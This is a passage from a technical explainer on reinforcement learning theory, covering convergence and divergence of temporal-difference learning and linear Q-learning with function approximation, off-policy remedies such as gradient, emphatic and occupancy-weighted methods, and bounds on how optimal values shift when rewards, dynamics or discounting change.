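so ΠU is never longer than U. The two steps together are a contraction with factor γ, and Banach's theorem supplies a single fixed point. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that temporal-difference learning reaches it with probability 1 during one endless run, provided that the policy keeps returning to every state and doesn't cycle through them in a fixed rhythm. The state space may even be infinite.

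The fixed point V̂ is generally not the true value function V_π, and it isn't the closest representable function ΠV_π either. The theorem limits its error:

‖V̂ − V_π‖_d ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × ‖ΠV_π − V_π‖_d

Since V̂ = ΠT_πV̂ and ΠV_π = ΠT_πV_π, the distance from V̂ to ΠV_π is at most γ times the distance from V̂ to V_π. By the triangle inequality, the distance from V̂ to V_π is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the distance from ΠV_π to V_π. Using Pythagoras's theorem instead reduces this factor to 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 2.3 instead of 10 at γ = 0.9, and 7.1 instead of 100 at γ = 0.99.

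Suppose a fair coin toss chooses the next state at every step, and state 1 gives a reward of 1 while state 2 gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 5.5 and 4.5. If the estimates are restricted to the form (θ, 2θ), the best fit is θ = 2.9, which gives 2.9 and 5.8. Temporal-difference learning converges to θ ≈ 1.05, which gives 1.05 and 2.11. Its root-mean-square error is 3.57, about 1.7 times the best fit's 2.06. The agent has solved its equation, but its estimates are still far from the true values, partly because the features are poor and partly because it built its targets from its own poor estimates.

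Longer targets reduce the second problem. An agent can add up n observed rewards before using its value estimate. TD(λ) averages the targets for all n, with weights proportional to λⁿ⁻¹. Rawat gives the contraction factor as γ(1 − λ)/(1 − λγ) and the error factor as (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, these are 0.82 and 5.5. At λ = 1, the agent uses only observed rewards and converges to the best fit, which is 2.9 in the coin example. However, the sum of many random rewards is a noisy target. A higher λ can also restore convergence under the wrong weights. In the θ, 2θ example with equal weights, λ = 0.5 lowers the factor multiplying θ from 1.08 to 0.98.

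The proof requires the representable functions to form a flat set, such as a line or a plane, because projecting onto a curved set can move two points farther apart. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a nonlinear approximator whose representable functions lie on a spiral. Its estimates diverge even though the states have the right weights.

### Data from another policy

Agents often can't weight states as the theorem requires, because they may need to explore or reuse old data, or someone may want to estimate a policy's return before running it. Sutton and Barto's textbook uses the term "deadly triad" for the combination of function approximation, off-policy data and targets built from the agent's own estimates.

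Off-policy weights can also leave the projected equation without a solution. In the θ, 2θ example, let γ be 0.9 and put exactly a third of the weight on state 1. Each round then multiplies θ by 1, so every θ solves the equation. With nonzero rewards, the equation becomes θ = θ + c for some constant c, which has no solution unless c is zero.

When the weight on state 1 is just below a third, the projected equation has one solution, but it can be far from the true values. Suppose the rewards are −0.79 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, so that the true values are 1.01 and 2. The formula can produce 1 and 2, which is nearly exact. But with 33.3% of the weight on state 1, the only solution is θ ≈ 9.3, which gives values of 9.3 and 18.7. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) cites earlier proofs that the fixed point can be arbitrarily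 inaccurate even when the best fit is good. Under on-policy weighting, the error bound rules this out.

Leemon Baird's star problem of 1995 is the standard larger example. Five outer states all lead to a sixth, which leads back to itself, and again every reward is zero. Each state's estimate combines a parameter shared by all states with one specific to that state. As Rawat explains, if the estimate for the centre is large, updates at the five outer states raise the shared parameter, and only updates at the centre lower it. If all six states are trained equally often, there are five increases for each decrease, and the shared parameter grows without limit when γ is close enough to 1. On-policy data would come almost entirely from the centre.

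The star example fails for a different reason than the θ, 2θ example. Its parameters can represent any six values, so a complete least-squares fit would reproduce the Bellman step exactly and converge. Temporal-difference learning takes only partial steps, which diverge because correcting one state's value changes the others before they have been corrected.

### Approximators that only average

Since T_π is a contraction in the maximum norm, one way to restore convergence is to use an approximator that never enlarges differences in that norm. Geoffrey Gordon identified such approximators in 1995. The agent stores values at some reference states and estimates the value of any other state as an average of them, with fixed, non-negative weights that add up to 1. Examples include interpolation on a grid and grouping similar states under one value. If two sets of stored values differ by at most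 1, so do their averages. Each round therefore still shrinks distances by the factor γ, whatever the data weights. The same argument applies to the operator with a maximum.

The doubling in the θ, 2θ example breaks this rule, but storing one number for both states would obey it. The restriction is severe because an average lies between the smallest and largest stored values, so an averager can't extend a trend beyond its reference states as a fitted straight line would. The error bound again has the factor 1/(1 − γ), but in the maximum norm.

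Wang (2026), in *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation*, extends the idea to infinitely many parameters and to data from a single run. One map turns the parameters into a Q-function. A second map turns the updated Q-function back into parameters by averaging over the state-action pairs that the agent visits. Neither map enlarges differences, so the full update remains a contraction. After n steps, the sampling error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and it depends on the number of distinguishable parameters rather than the total number. Wang applies this to a pretrained network in which only the last layer continues to learn. Two neurons that respond alike in all situations then count almost as one, so a very wide network need not require much more data. As with any averager, the accuracy of the limit is restricted by what the two maps can represent.

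### Gradient methods

Temporal-difference learning treats its target as a constant, although the target changes with θ. Its updates therefore don't follow the gradient of any fixed objective, and they can move the estimates away from a solution. Gradient methods instead use gradient descent to reduce the squared distance between V_θ and ΠT_πV_θ, which is zero exactly when V_θ solves the projected equation.

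In the θ, 2θ example with equal weights and γ = 0.9, one round takes θ to 1.08θ. The squared distance between the old and new values, weighted by the data, is 0.016θ². Gradient descent on half this squared distance changes θ by −0.016αθ per step, whereas temporal-difference learning changes it by +0.2αθ. The gradient method converges, but its steps are less than a tenth as large.

The slope contains a product of two averages over transitions, and a single transition can't give an unbiased estimate of that product. The agent therefore learns a second set of parameters to estimate one of the averages, usually with larger step sizes so that the estimate stays current as the value parameters change. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that the two main versions, GTD2 and TDC, converge to the projected fixed point on off-policy data.

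How TDC's speed compares with that of ordinary temporal-difference learning depends on the problem. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the original gradient method as slow and TDC as nearly as fast as the ordinary method. But in the θ, 2θ example with on-policy weights, the ordinary method changes θ by −0.4αθ on average, while TDC changes it by only −0.04αθ once its second set of parameters has settled. The paper also proves that TDC converges when the agent uses TD(λ)'s longer targets. Earlier proofs covered only variants that force the parameters back into a bounded region.

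Gradient methods remove the instability but do not change the fixed point. In the example with true values of 1.01 and 2, they would still converge to 9.3 and 18.7. They would also converge extremely slowly, because the objective is almost flat when the equation is close to having no solution.

### Emphatic methods

Another approach changes the weights. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, multiply each update by a number that reflects how much the evaluated policy would use the current state. The number, called the follow-on trace, starts at 1 and changes at every step:

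F_t = 1 + γ ρ_{t−1} F_{t−1}

Here ρ is the evaluated policy's probability of the action taken, divided by that action's probability under the policy that gathers the data. The trace grows while the agent does what the evaluated policy would do, and drops back to 1 after an action that the evaluated policy never takes. In the general form, the user can replace the 1 with a measure of interest in each state. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) describes the method as passing this interest along the evaluated policy's transitions.

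Sutton and colleagues showed that the weighting makes the expected update stable, but the updates an agent actually makes can still be unstable. Suppose both states in the θ, 2θ example allow a move to state 1 or state 2. The evaluated policy always moves to state 2, but the agent gathering the data does so with probability 0.1. The ratio ρ is then 10 for a move to state 2 and 0 for a move to state 1, so θ doesn't change after a move to state 1. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the updates after moves to state 2 are as follows.

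| Moves to state 2 in a row so far | Share of steps | Trace F | Factor on θ at the next move to state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 9% | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 91 | −2.64 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 820 | −31.8 |
| 4 | 0.009% | 7,381 | −294 |

The factor that multiplies θ averages 0.971 over all steps, including those that leave θ unchanged, so the expected update shrinks θ. But the estimate after many steps depends on the product of the individual factors, which grows if the average logarithm of their absolute values is positive. Here that average is about +0.0036 per step, so the magnitude of θ grows without limit with probability 1, doubling roughly every 200 steps. Most updates increase θ by 8%. The corrections that should outweigh these increases come from rare streaks, and they overshoot so far that θ ends up with the opposite sign and a larger magnitude than before.

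A small enough step size prevents this divergence, but learning is then slow. The estimates still diverge at α = 0.001. At α = 0.0001 they converge, but θ takes nearly 30,000 steps to halve. Zhang and Whiteson (2021) credit Huizhen Yu with a 2015 proof that emphatic learning converges in the limit under general conditions, though the proof doesn't guarantee a useful speed. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Centered Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning*, still treat the high variance of the trace as a tradeoff for its better projection.

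Zhang and Whiteson's remedy is to truncate the trace to a fixed number of past steps. This limits the trace's magnitude, but a short trace may lose the stability it was meant to provide. In the example, the expected update still diverges when the trace goes back one step. With two steps it barely contracts, and with three it contracts about a tenth as fast as with the full trace.

### Occupancy weighting

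The emphatic trace is a noisy estimate of a quantity that an agent could estimate directly. In the example, the trace averages 91 over all visits to state 2, but on a single visit it may be 10 or 7,381. Van der Laan and Kallus estimate such weights once, as a function of the state and action, and reuse them in every round of a regression.

They weight each squared error in the regression by the ratio of the discounted occupancy d_β to the actual distribution of the data, and change nothing else. This occupancy is the distribution of states and actions the agent would visit if it started in a state from the data and followed the evaluated policy, stopping after each step with probability 1 − β.

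The contraction proof is close to the on-policy one. Taking one more step of the policy from d_β can raise the probability of any state-action pair by at most a factor of 1/β, because β times the distribution after that step is part of d_β. The Bellman step therefore multiplies distances in the d_β norm by at most γ/√β, which is below 1 if β is larger than γ². For β = γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.95. In the θ, 2θ example with equal amounts of data from both states, the weighting lowers the share of state 1 from 50% to 5%, and the actual factor falls from 1.08 to 0.91.

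The usual alternative is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that applying T_π to any representable function gives another representable function. The projection then leaves the result of T_π unchanged, so the exact contraction still holds. But adding functions to a class can destroy completeness, so a richer approximator won't necessarily fix the problem. In the θ, 2θ example, the class is complete if zero is the only representable function. Adding the other multiples of (1, 2) makes it incomplete, because the Bellman step takes (1, 2) to (1.8, 1.8), which is not a multiple of (1, 2).

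Occupancy weighting doesn't need completeness if the weights are exact, and its fixed point is correct whenever the true values are representable. When they aren't, the error can be up to 1/(1 − γ/√β) times that of the best fit, or 19.5 times when γ/√β is about 0.95. The agent has to estimate the weights, however, and van der Laan and Kallus find that errors in the weights harm the value estimates more the further the function class is from complete. The harm is much smaller if the true values are exactly representable.

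The data must also contain every action that the evaluated policy might take, since weighting can't replace missing observations. Raising β towards 1 improves the contraction but makes the weights more uneven, so a few observations may dominate the regression. The theorem also requires a convex class, in which the average of any two representable functions is also representable. This is true of linear formulas but not of ordinary neural networks of fixed size.

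## Can an approximating agent that improves its policy have no solution, or several?

When the agent improves its policy, the equation can have no solution, several solutions, or a single one that leads to a poor policy, even with a linear value formula and data from the agent's own policy. If the policy is fixed, those two conditions guarantee exactly one solution. The estimates of an agent that improves its policy can therefore meet three increasingly strict standards. Bounded estimates stay within a finite region but may move around in it forever. Convergent estimates settle on one solution. Correct estimates settle on a solution that ranks the actions properly, which convergence doesn't ensure.

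### The policy changes its own data

A greedy policy depends only on the order of the estimates. Raising an action's estimate has no effect on the policy until that estimate becomes the highest, and then the policy switches completely to that action. The switch changes which states the agent visits, and so which states count most when it fits its parameters. Because the states share those parameters, the new data also change the estimates for states the agent no longer visits, which can reverse the order again.

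This problem doesn't arise when the agent stores its values in a table, because T is a contraction in the maximum norm, which doesn't depend on the states the agent visits. The on-policy theorem instead weights each state by how often the policy visits it, and an update that shrinks distances under one policy's weights may enlarge them under another's.

### Three small problems

Geoffrey Gordon observed in 1996 that SARSA, which learns the Q-function of the policy in use, can switch between policies forever if that policy is mostly greedy. Daniela de Farias and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2000 that this kind of oscillation can occur even without noise or small samples. If each exact Bellman step is followed by a projection that uses the current greedy policy's weights, the iteration can oscillate and may have no fixed point. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when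 Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) builds three small problems to test how good the resulting policies are.

In all three problems, the agent starts in state A and makes one decision. Going left takes it through B and D, and going right takes it through C and E. The episode then ends. Without discounting, going left earns 0 in total and going right earns 2, so right is always better. The approximation stores one number for both B and E and another for both C and D. The problems differ only in when the rewards arrive along each path.

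In the first problem, the agent loses 1 on leaving B and gains 1 on leaving D, so the true values are 0 for B and 1 for D. On the other path, it loses 1 on leaving C and gains 3 on leaving E, so the true values are 2 for C and 3 for E. Suppose the agent starts by going left. It visits B and D and fits their values exactly, which sets the shared estimate for B and E to 0 and the shared estimate for C and D to 1. At A, going right to C now looks better than going left to B, so the agent switches to going right. It then visits C and E and fits their values exactly, which sets the estimate for C and D to 2 and the estimate for B and E to 3. Going left now looks better, so the agent switches back.

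| Problem | True values of B, C, D, E | Estimates for B and C after going left | Estimates for B and C after going right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 0, 2, 1, 3 | 0 and 1, so go right | 3 and 2, so go left | Switches forever |
| Two fixed points | 0, 2, −1, −1 | 0 and −1, so stay left | −1 and 2, so stay right | Keeps the policy it starts with |
| Worst case | 0, 2, −1, 3 | 0 and −1, so stay left | 3 and 2, so go left | Always ends with the worse policy |

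In every round, the estimates are exactly right for every state the agent visits. The errors are in the estimates for states on the other path, and the agent needs one of those estimates to choose at A. A small error on the agent's own data is therefore weak evidence that its next policy will be an improvement. In the worst-case problem, the approximation can represent the better policy and evaluate it without error, yet the agent abandons that policy right after evaluating it.

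The calculation above uses complete returns, so the problem doesn't come from building targets out of the agent's own estimates. Young and Sutton prove that repeated Bellman steps with projection have the same fixed points in these problems. They also ran three learning methods 30 times each. Q-learning oscillated in the first problem, and all three methods consistently ended with the worse policy in the third. In a similar problem, a neural network with two hidden units also ended with the worse policy in most runs, but a network with four learned the better one.

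Policy-gradient methods that use complete returns don't have this weakness. They adjust the policy in the direction that raises the expected return, so the best policy they can represent is always a fixed point. But complete returns are noisy, and reducing this noise is the main reason to use value estimates.

### Smoothing the policy

The oscillating problem has no solution because the policy changes abruptly when the value estimates of two actions cross. Exploration alone doesn't prevent this. An ε-greedy agent, which takes a random action with probability ε and the greedy action otherwise, still switches abruptly at that point.

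*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (Lim and Lee, 2025) shows that the equation can have no solution or more than one. Its example has a single state and two actions, with rewards of 0.5 and −0.78. The agent learns one parameter, θ, and estimates the actions' values as 0.45θ and 0.79θ. The discount factor γ is 0.99. If θ is positive, the second action has the higher estimate, but its negative rewards push θ below zero. If θ is negative, the first action has the higher estimate, and its positive rewards push θ back above zero. If the agent takes the action with the lower estimate with probability p, the equation has no solution when p is below about 0.27, one when p is between 0.27 and 0.73, and two when p is above 0.73.

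An agent that learns from its own data always has at least one solution if its policy changes continuously with its estimates. Any parameters θ produce a policy, and by the on-policy theorem that policy's projected Bellman equation has exactly one answer, G(θ). The agent's parameters are a solution if G(θ) = θ. If every action keeps at least some minimum probability, all the answers lie within a ball of fixed size, and G changes continuously with θ. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so at least one θ satisfies G(θ) = θ.

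With one parameter, the ball in the theorem is an interval. The graph of G starts on or above the diagonal G(θ) = θ at the left end and finishes on or below it at the right end. A continuous graph must therefore meet the diagonal, but the graph for a greedy policy can jump across it. A continuous graph can also cross the diagonal three times, so the argument doesn't prove that the solution is unique.

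In Young and Sutton's oscillating problem, suppose the agent goes right with probability ρ, given by the Boltzmann rule with sharpness β. The estimates are then 3ρ for B and 1 + ρ for C. They are equal at ρ = ½, and the Boltzmann rule gives ½ when the estimates are equal, so a solution exists for every β. This solution earns 1 on average, half of what going right earns. An agent that fully re-evaluates its policy in each round may not reach it. At β = 10, any small deviation from ½ grows until the agent again alternates between going left almost always and going right almost always. An agent that takes small steps does reach the solution, and the two methods in Young and Sutton's experiments that gradually adjusted a random policy settled on policies of this kind.

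In the problem with two fixed points, the difference between the estimates for C and B is 4ρ − 1. At β = 1 there is one solution, in which the agent goes right 94% of the time. At β = 10 there are three, with ρ close to 0, about 0.22 and close to 1. The solution is unique at β = 1 because the smoother policy responds only weakly to changes in the estimates.

*An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro, 2008) turns this observation into a theorem about SARSA with a linear formula and finitely many states. SARSA converges with probability 1 if the agent gives every action at least a minimum probability and its policy changes with θ no faster than some limit. The limit depends on the problem, the features, γ and the amount of exploration. To approach optimal behaviour, an agent would have to reduce exploration to zero, but this makes the policy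 increasingly like the greedy one, and the theorem's conditions eventually fail.

### Training with a policy that ignores the estimates

An alternative is to gather data with a fixed policy, such as choosing actions by coin toss, while Q-learning estimates the values of the best policy. This way, the estimates can't affect the data. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026) calls such a training policy oblivious and shows that this approach can fail even with one parameter.

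A single state with two actions is enough to reproduce their three cases. Both actions lead back to the same state, the estimates are θ and 3θ, and a fair coin chooses the action. The average feature is 2 and the average squared feature is 5. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, the average Q-learning update is the step size times

(r₁ + 3r₂)/2 + 2γ·max(θ, 3θ) − 5θ

A solution is a value of θ at which this expression is zero. The maximum is 3θ for positive θ and θ for negative θ, so the expression's graph is two straight lines that meet at θ = 0. At γ = 0.9, their slopes are 0.4 on the positive side and −3.2 on the negative side.

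| γ | Rewards r₁ and r₂ | Solutions | What Q-learning does on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 and 0.2 | θ = 4 | Converges to 4 from any start |
| 0.9 | −1 and −0.2 | θ = −0.25 and θ = 2 | Converges to −0.25 from below 2, and grows without limit from above 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 and 0.2 | None | Grows without limit from any start |

The general rule compares two averages over the training data, the average squared feature and the average product of the current feature with the largest feature available at the next state. If γ times the second average is smaller than the first, there is exactly one solution and it is stable. Otherwise, apart from borderline cases, there are two solutions or none, depending on the sign of the average product of feature and reward. Mehta and Meyn use costs instead of rewards, so a positive average product of feature and cost gives two solutions and a negative one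 gives none. (Their proposition swaps these two signs, but their plots are correct.) In their example, the state drifts randomly and the cost includes a term for one of the actions. Changing the weight of that term from 10 to −10 reduces the number of solutions from two to zero.

In the table's second row, the unstable solution gives the better policy. At θ = 2 the estimates are 2 and 6, which are far from the true values because all rewards are negative, but they correctly rank the second action first. Q-learning converges to θ = −0.25, where the ranking is wrong. Lim and Lee construct a similar problem for ε-greedy training, in which more exploration adds a solution that has the optimal policy but that Q-learning can't converge to.

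### Bounded estimates

Nearly greedy training prevents the unlimited growth. Suppose the agent in the third row of the table takes the action with the higher estimate, except on a share ε of steps, when it acts at random. For positive θ, the slope of the average update becomes −0.9 + 1.3ε, which is negative when ε is below about 0.69, so large estimates shrink. This happens because the agent's data now come mostly from the policy whose values it is estimating, so the on-policy theorem nearly applies.

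Sean Meyn proved a general version of this in 2024 for a training policy called the tamed Gibbs policy. With probability ε, the agent chooses an action at random. Otherwise it uses a Boltzmann rule whose sharpness is

κ/√(1 + ‖θ‖²)

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector. An ordinary Boltzmann policy becomes sharper as the estimates grow. Dividing by the length cancels this effect, so doubling parameters that are already large hardly changes the policy. For small enough ε and large enough κ, linear Q-learning stays within a bounded region from any start, and its projected equation has at least one solution. The features must be linearly independent under purely random actions.

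The theorem does not cover convergence or uniqueness. According to van der Laan and Kallus, later work calculated how fast the estimates approach a bounded set but did not show that they approach any particular solution in it. Gordon proved a similar result for SARSA in 2001, but Young and Sutton point out that it gives little information about how good the policies in the set are.

Mehta and Meyn show that with one parameter, Q-learning under this policy converges with probability 1 to one of finitely many solutions, though which one may depend on chance. With two parameters, it may instead follow a closed loop forever, and with more than two, its behaviour can be even more complicated.

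Even a unique and stable solution may be poor. In the third row of the table, greedy training without exploration has the single solution θ = 2/3. The estimate for the second action is then 2, which is what an agent earns at γ = 0.9 by always taking that action, but it would earn 10 by always taking the first. The formula ranks the first action higher only if θ is negative, which would make both estimates negative even though the actual rewards are positive.

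### Two solutions with a perfect formula

Such failures can occur even when the agent's formula can represent the true values. Mehta and Meyn show this with a problem that has two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. The agent minimises costs, and it estimates the Q-function as a weighted sum of two features. The first feature is the true Q-function, so the weights (1, 0) are exactly right.

The second feature is the Q-function of another problem, which has the same transitions but different costs.

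| State and action | Actual cost | Cost in the other problem | First feature (true Q-function) | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 0, action 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.94 | 6.56 |
| State 0, action 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 2.92 | 8.57 |
| State 1, action 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 | 4.41 | 5.41 |
| State 1, action 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.92 | 3.68 |

(The paper prints 3.56 instead of 6.56 in the last column, but its costs and transitions give 6.56.)

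Under the true Q-function, action 1 has the lower cost in both states. Under the second feature, the best choice is action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1. For those two state-action pairs, the actual cost equals the cost in the other problem. A greedy agent with weights (0, 1) therefore observes only costs that agree with its estimates. Its Bellman error is zero at every state and action it visits, so (0, 1) is a second solution.

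The second policy costs 6.56 from state 0 and 3.68 from state 1, compared with 2.92 and 1.92 for the best policy. The agent could easily discover its mistake by experiment. It estimates that taking action 1 once in state 0 and then returning to the second policy would cost 8.57 in total, but the actual cost is 5.10, which is less than the 6.56 for following the second policy throughout.

Both solutions are stable. Near either one, no two estimates are close enough to swap order, so the greedy policy doesn't change. Q-learning then behaves like on-policy evaluation of a fixed policy, which converges. A little randomness in the policy moves the second solution slightly without removing it. With a tamed Gibbs policy at κ = 20 and ε = 0.001, it lies at (0.0076, 0.9942).

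Mehta and Meyn ran Q-learning 500 times with these settings, for 5,000 steps each, always starting from the weights (0.5, 0.6). They chose this starting point so that the runs would divide roughly equally between the two solutions, and the runs did. Only the random transitions and actions differed between runs. At ε = 0.001, an agent makes about five purely random choices in 5,000 steps, so a run near the second solution has little chance to learn the cost of action 1 in state 0.

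They suggest running the algorithm many times, estimating the cost of each resulting policy, and keeping the best. This works here because about half the runs succeed. But it requires a way to test policies, which an agent with only one run in the real world may not have.

Minimising the squared Bellman error directly doesn't help either, because under the same training policy it has two local minima, and gradient descent converges to one or the other.

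In the two-state problem, choosing every action at random makes the correct weights (1, 0) the only solution, and Q-learning reaches them from any start. The agent then observes all four costs, including the two that contradict the second feature. Mehta and Meyn know of no theory that explains this success, and purely random training leaves the one-parameter example without a solution. More exploration gives the agent better information about actions it would otherwise avoid, but it also moves the data further from the policy whose values the agent is estimating. Which effect matters more depends on the features and the problem.

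### Conditions for a unique solution

Some conditions guarantee both a unique solution and convergence to it, if the training policy is fixed. Lim and Lee's condition applies to the matrices that govern the average update, one for each greedy policy. The entry in row i and column j shows how raising parameter j changes the average update of parameter i. In every row of every matrix, the diagonal entry must be negative, and its absolute value must exceed the sum of the other entries' absolute values. Each parameter's correction of its own error then outweighs the combined influence of the others, so the largest difference between corresponding entries of two parameter vectors always shrinks.

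A table meets this condition as long as every state-action pair keeps appearing in the data. If a pair makes up a share d of the data, its diagonal entry outweighs the rest of the row by at least (1 − γ)d. In the one-parameter example at γ = 0.9, each matrix is a single number, either 0.4 or −3.2, and the condition fails because 0.4 is positive. The condition is generally harder to meet with more features, because each row is longer.

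Adding a penalty that pulls all parameters towards zero can enforce it. The penalty subtracts ηθ from the average update, and Lim and Lee show that η > 3 is enough if the features are scaled to be small. But the penalty also changes the solution. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.2, which has no solution without a penalty, θ depends more on the penalty than on the rewards. It is 8 for η = 0.5 and about 0.31 for η = 3.

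An older condition, from the corrected version of Melo and colleagues' paper, compares the actions in the training data with the greedy ones. For every weighted sum of the features, its average square over the actions in the data must exceed 2γ² times its average square over the greedy actions, whichever policy is greedy. If the feature vectors have the same length for all actions, the condition can hold only when γ is below about 0.71. Melo and colleagues say the condition will seldom hold in practice.

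Lee and Lim later developed a less restrictive test in *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026). It starts from the fact that when several estimates change, their maximum changes by an amount between the smallest and the largest of those changes. The difference between two parameter vectors after one average update is therefore some matrix times the difference before it. That matrix is always a weighted average of a finite set of matrices, one for each deterministic policy. The weights can change at every step, as the greedy actions change.

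The test is the joint spectral radius, which is the highest long-run growth factor per step over all possible sequences of the matrices. Checking each matrix alone isn't enough, because alternating between two matrices that each shrink vectors in the long run can still produce growth. If the joint spectral radius is below 1, there is a norm in which every update is a contraction, so by Banach's theorem there is exactly one solution, and the average updates converge to it geometrically. The condition holds in one of the paper's examples, with three states, two actions and three features, because each of the eight matrices shrinks every vector to at most 0.968 times its length.

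The test can fail even when Q-learning converges. One example has a single state and two actions with estimates θ and −2θ, zero rewards and γ = 0.9. The first action makes up 90% of the data, and the step size is 0.9. An average update multiplies θ by 0.397 when the first action has the higher estimate, and by −1.304 when the second does. The joint spectral radius is 1.304, the larger factor in absolute value, because it allows for the second factor repeating indefinitely, which would make θ grow without limit. But the second action has the higher estimate only when θ is negative, and one multiplication by −1.304 makes θ positive. From then on, the factor is always 0.397 and θ converges to zero.

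These guarantees also depend on the algorithm. In Baird's star problem, full rounds of a Bellman step and a projection converge, but small steps diverge. The reverse happens in Lee and Lim's simplest example, where each full round multiplies θ by about −4, while Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 reaches the solution in a single average update.

Verifying any of these conditions takes more knowledge than a learning agent usually has. The matrices depend on the transition probabilities, and each deterministic policy has its own matrix. With two actions per state, three states give eight policies, and 100 states give about 10³⁰.

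## How far does the solution move when rewards, dynamics or discounting change?

If no reward changes by more than Δ, no optimal value changes by more than Δ/(1 − γ). Similar bounds hold for changes in transition probabilities and the discount factor. A small change in the problem therefore moves the solution only a little, but it can change which action is best, and the agent's estimates take time to reach the new solution. This section assumes that the changes come from outside rather than from the agent's own behaviour, and that the agent's values are exact or stored in a table.

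### Changes in rewards

In the two-state problem, staying in A gives a reward of 1, going to B gives 0, and B gives 2 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the values are 18 for A and 20 for B. If B's reward falls from 2 to 1, V(B) falls from 20 to 10. An agent in A that keeps the old policy of going to B then gets a discounted return of 9, while one that stays in A forever gets 10. The best action in A therefore changes to staying, and V(A) falls from 18 to 10.

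Csáji and Monostori give the general bound, in which r₁ and r₂ are the old and new rewards and V₁ and V₂ the optimal values:

‖V₁ − V₂‖ ≤ ‖r₁ − r₂‖ / (1 − γ)

In the example the bound is 1/0.1 = 10, exactly the change in V(B).

A short proof in *Tracking Drift* (2026) works for any two contractions with factor γ. Let T₁ and T₂ be the Bellman operators of the two problems, so that V₁ = T₁V₁ and V₂ = T₂V₂. Going from T₁V₁ to T₂V₂ by way of T₁V₂ gives

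‖V₁ − V₂‖ ≤ ‖T₁V₁ − T₁V₂‖ + ‖T₁V₂ − T₂V₂‖ ≤ γ‖V₁ − V₂‖ + ‖T₁V₂ − T₂V₂‖

Moving the γ term to the left and dividing by 1 − γ leaves

‖V₁ − V₂‖ ≤ ‖T₁V₂ − T₂V₂‖ / (1 − γ)

The right-hand side applies both operators to the same values. If only the rewards differ, each action's value differs by at most ‖r₁ − r₂‖, and taking the maximum over actions can't increase this difference.

The values change continuously, but the best action can switch abruptly. If B pays b per step, V(A) is the larger of 10 and 9b, so the best action switches at b ≈ 1.11. Reducing b from 2 to 1.12 doesn't change the best action, but reducing it further to 1.10 does, even though the values barely change. The distance to such a switch depends on the action gap, the difference between the best and second-best Q-values in a state. The reward bound also applies to Q-values, so the best action can't change while the gap is larger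 than 2Δ/(1 − γ). This test is conservative. The gap in A is 0.8 when b = 2, so the test covers reward changes of only up to 0.04, although B's reward alone can fall by 0.88 without changing the policy.

*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (Zhang, Imani and Lan, 2026) bounds the movement of the optimal values by a sum of three terms, one each for the problem's total drift, how much the drift speeds up or slows down, and how long the problem stays near a tie between actions. If only the rewards change, the total drift divided by 1 − γ is enough to bound this movement, because the bounds for successive small changes add up. The other two quantities are more useful for deciding how an agent should learn. In the paper's experiments, agents that adjusted their learning or planning to estimates of all three quantities tracked changes better than agents with fixed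 settings, especially when the problem oscillated or the best action switched often.

### Changes in dynamics and discounting

For a change in transition probabilities from P₁ to P₂, Csáji and Monostori prove

‖V₁ − V₂‖ ≤ γ‖r‖ / (1 − γ)² × ‖P₁ − P₂‖₁

Here ‖r‖ is the largest absolute reward, and ‖P₁ − P₂‖₁ is the largest sum, over all state-action pairs, of the absolute changes in next-state probabilities. The bound has a second factor of 1/(1 − γ) because arriving in a different state can change the whole future return, which may be as large as ‖r‖/(1 − γ).

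Suppose B acquires a 1% chance per step of breaking down and giving no reward from then on. Its value then satisfies V(B) = 2 + 0.9 × 0.99 × V(B), which gives 18.35, down 1.65 from 20. One percentage point of probability has moved from one next state to another, so the absolute changes in probability sum to 0.02 and the bound is 3.6. The bound is about twice as large as it needs to be here because it also covers problems with negative rewards. An earlier bound multiplied the largest change in any single probability by the number of states. In a problem with 1,000 states, if an action that always led to one state now always leads to another, the earlier bound is 500 times as large as this one.

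For a change in the discount factor from γ₁ to γ₂, the bound is

‖V₁ − V₂‖ ≤ |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) × ‖r‖

A constant reward of 2 is worth 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. The bound gives 0.09/(0.1 × 0.01) × 2 = 180, which equals the difference. Unlike the other two bounds, this one isn't a fixed multiple of the change. No fixed multiple would work, because as γ rises from 0 towards 1, it changes by less than 1 while the value of a constant reward grows without limit. A fixed multiple exists if the designer keeps γ under a ceiling below 1, such as 0.99.

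A change in γ can also be rewritten as a change in rewards. Csáji and Monostori add (γ₂ − γ₁) times the expected new value of the next state to each reward and keep the old discount factor. For B, the new reward is 2 + 0.09 × 200 = 20, which gives a value of 200 at γ = 0.9.

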